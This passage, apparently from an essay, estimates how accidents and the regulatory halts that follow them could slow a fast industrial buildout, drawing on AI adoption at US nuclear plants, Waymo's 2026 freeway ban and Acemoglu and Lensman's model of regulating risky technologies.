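The American nuclear industry shows how quickly one tool can spread. Operators of nearly all of the country's 94 reactors received offers to use AI in their operations in 2026, and most accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports that an AI assistant called NIVA became available in August to plants that belong to the main industry organizations. NIVA helps the people who run plants, not the regulators who license them, but if staff at many plants ask it about the same valve, a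 wrong answer could reach all of them.

An organizer can test an AI reviewer by planting known faults in designs and counting how many it finds. This will probably overstate the reviewer's ability, because people can only plant faults they have thought of. The best protection is a check that does not depend on the model's output, such as filling a tank with water and raising the pressure. In the estimate, a good AI reviewer should lower the added risk at each site, but the chance of a defect shared across sites should fall much less if a similar model made the design.

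### Waymo's good record did not prevent a halt

If machines cause fewer accidents than people, the public might tolerate the accidents that remain. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, is a good test of this. According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 3.77, so Waymo's was 82% lower.

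Waymo raises the figure for human drivers to account for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles found 68% fewer crashes (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)).

California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, 2026. The week before, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three of the cars drove into a closed section of Route 101, and the next day a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo says nobody was hurt in the closure and no car hit anything. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Potter; Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous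 vehicles from state freeways*).

The average record was only partly relevant because Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. Injury counts also miss a car that drives into a work zone without hitting anyone.

The failure had also happened before. Waymo paused freeway rides in May after similar trouble in construction zones, and in June it reported more than a dozen such incursions to federal regulators. It resumed at the end of July with new software, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026). In November the state said that earlier fixes had not solved the problem. As with the 737 MAX, the authorities reacted much more strongly when a failure recurred. A software update can reach every machine quickly, but this case is a reason not to assume that it removes all of the added risk.

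The halt spread beyond the state that ordered it. Waymo paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On November 30 it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). But rides on ordinary streets continued. Waymo's good record may have helped keep the halt that narrow, though nobody has shown that it did.

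A better average record should lower p, the added risk of a disaster per site, but not h, the chance that a disaster causes a halt. If p falls by 82%, from 0.5% to 0.09%, and h stays at 60%, the chance of at least one halt at 100 sites falls from 26% to 5%. At 1,000 sites, the chance is 42% even with the lower p.

### Would the work just move somewhere else?

A halt in one place delays the whole buildout less if others continue, and Binder expects the work to move to whoever allows it. He argues that even if the United States and China both refused to build an automated economy, they would still have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots. The temptation would never fade, he says, and "someone would say yes". Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, another interview, discusses why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in such a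 race.

This is a strong argument that somebody will build. It is weaker as an argument that accidents won't slow them down, for four reasons.

Countries may share designs, so if a tank bursts in one, owners of the same tank elsewhere will want to know why, whether their country's rules are strict or permissive. Countries around the world grounded the 737 MAX, and California's order stopped freeway rides in Texas. A government that badly wants output can ignore the warning, but it will then be running equipment it knows may be defective.

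A permissive country may also need parts from strict ones. Binder's calculation assumes an economy with hundreds of industries, which few countries have. ASML, a Dutch company, has for years been the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government can refuse exports to a zone whose accidents alarm it. A refusal would hold back a small country much more than China. The effect would shrink each year as the permissive economy learned to make its own parts.

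Smoke, contaminated rivers and radiation cross borders, so neighbours can respond with lawsuits, tariffs or worse. Lawsuits are slow. For example, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in western Canada, damaged farms in Washington State in the 1920s, but an international tribunal did not finally set limits on its emissions until 1941. In an economy that doubles every year, capacity would grow a thousandfold in ten years, so only tariffs or a refusal to trade would come soon enough to matter.

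Finally, builders in different countries may depend on the same insurers. Large insurers pass part of their risk to reinsurers that operate worldwide, so a huge loss in one country can raise prices or end cover in another. This is the weakest of the four reasons in a military race, because a rich government can insure its own sites, as the US Navy in effect did at Port Chicago.

The gain from skipping review also depends on how fast the reviewed economy can grow. At growth rates of 0.70 without review and 0.59 with it, the economy that skips review takes more than six years to become twice as large as the other. If AI reviewers raised the slower rate to 0.66, that would take 17 years. A head start makes a difference sooner, but if AI has already cut the review to 6.4 months, skipping it gives about 45% more capacity instead of twice as much.

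If the people who can order a halt would lose by waiting, competition should therefore lower the estimate of h and shorten the expected halt. It should not lower p, and may well raise it. If competition halved h from 60% to 30%, the chance of a halt at 100 sites would fall from 26% to 14%.

### The economic case for going slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast a society should adopt a technology that raises growth but might turn out to be very harmful. Each sector of their model economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is some chance, μ, that the new technology will cause a disaster. If so, the disaster arrives at a rate of λ per year, and each sector that has switched has a chance, η, of being unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology when:

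extra output this year > μ × λ × η × the lasting loss if the sector is stuck

In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% a year and η is 50%, so the expected chance of getting stuck in a disaster is 0.5% a year at first. For the safest sector, the lasting loss equals 50 years of present output, so the expected loss is 25% of a year's output. That is far more than a slightly better technology adds at first.

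Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. After 20 years, μ has fallen from 20% to about 8%, while the new technology has pulled further ahead of the old one. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, the safest sector should switch after about 18 years and the most dangerous after about 40. If the new technology grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because a more capable technology does more damage, and because delaying gives up little compared with the value of the future.

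This result requires the damage to grow with the technology's capability, to exceed the benefits and to be partly irreversible. It also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few sectors have adopted the technology. That is doubtful for reactors and ammonia tanks, whose flaws appear mainly when people run them. If nobody builds any, people learn little by waiting, and building a few first would be better. Acemoglu and Lensman leave such experiments to future work.

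The model also requires the discount rate, 4% in the example, to be higher than the growth rate. An economy that doubles every year grows far faster than 4%, which makes the total value of its future output infinite in the model. Entering Binder's growth rate therefore can't show that nobody should build anything. The published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), says only that adoption should "typically" start slowly and then accelerate.

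The attention to irreversible harm carries over to a buildout. Owners can replace a bad tank within months, but they can't quickly clean an aquifer or redesign 456 reactors that a region already depends on. Acemoglu and Lensman show that some rule that lets less dangerous sectors adopt a new technology freely and makes the most dangerous wait is better than no regulation. Planners could, for example, build warehouses and solar farms first and large chemical plants later.

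*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) uses a different model and finds that, in many scenarios, making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them beforehand. That is plausible for an explosion with known victims and a solvent owner, but much less plausible for a cancer that appears 30 years later or a builder in a country whose courts foreign victims cannot use.

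Acemoglu and Lensman's ideal path is also the one a single planner would choose for everyone together. The companies in their model adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage, but none of them loses anything when another goes first. Countries do lose when a rival goes first, so the model can't be used to predict what they will do.

### Two settings of the estimate

The table applies the formula for recurring halts to 1,000 sites. In both columns, the economy would grow at 0.70 a year without halts, and the disasters are independent.

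| | Accidents barely delay growth | Accidents dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 per site; robots do 95% of the work | 2,000 per site, many of them new |
| Location | Far from towns | Beside towns |
| Review | Independent AI reviewers and physical tests | None, or only by the AI model that made the design |
| Added disaster risk per site per year | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Chance that a disaster stops every site | 30% | 60% |
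| Average halt | 3 months | 7.6 months |
| Growth rate after halts | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Doubling time | About 1 year | 2.9 years |
| Additional deaths per year of work | About 2 | About 310 |

The death estimates are based on the assumptions that a disaster kills two people at a remote site and 50 beside a town, and that weaker inspection raises the rate of ordinary accidents by 10% in the first column and 35% in the second. An economy with slow, conventional review grows at 0.59, so it would fall behind the economy in the first column and easily overtake the one in the second.

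Of the three fixes considered here, making each site safer would help the second economy most. Cutting the risk per site to 0.05% would raise growth from 0.24 to 0.59, as fast as with conventional review, and would also prevent nine in ten of the disasters. Cutting halts to three months would raise growth to 0.40, and halving the chance of a halt would raise it to 0.36.
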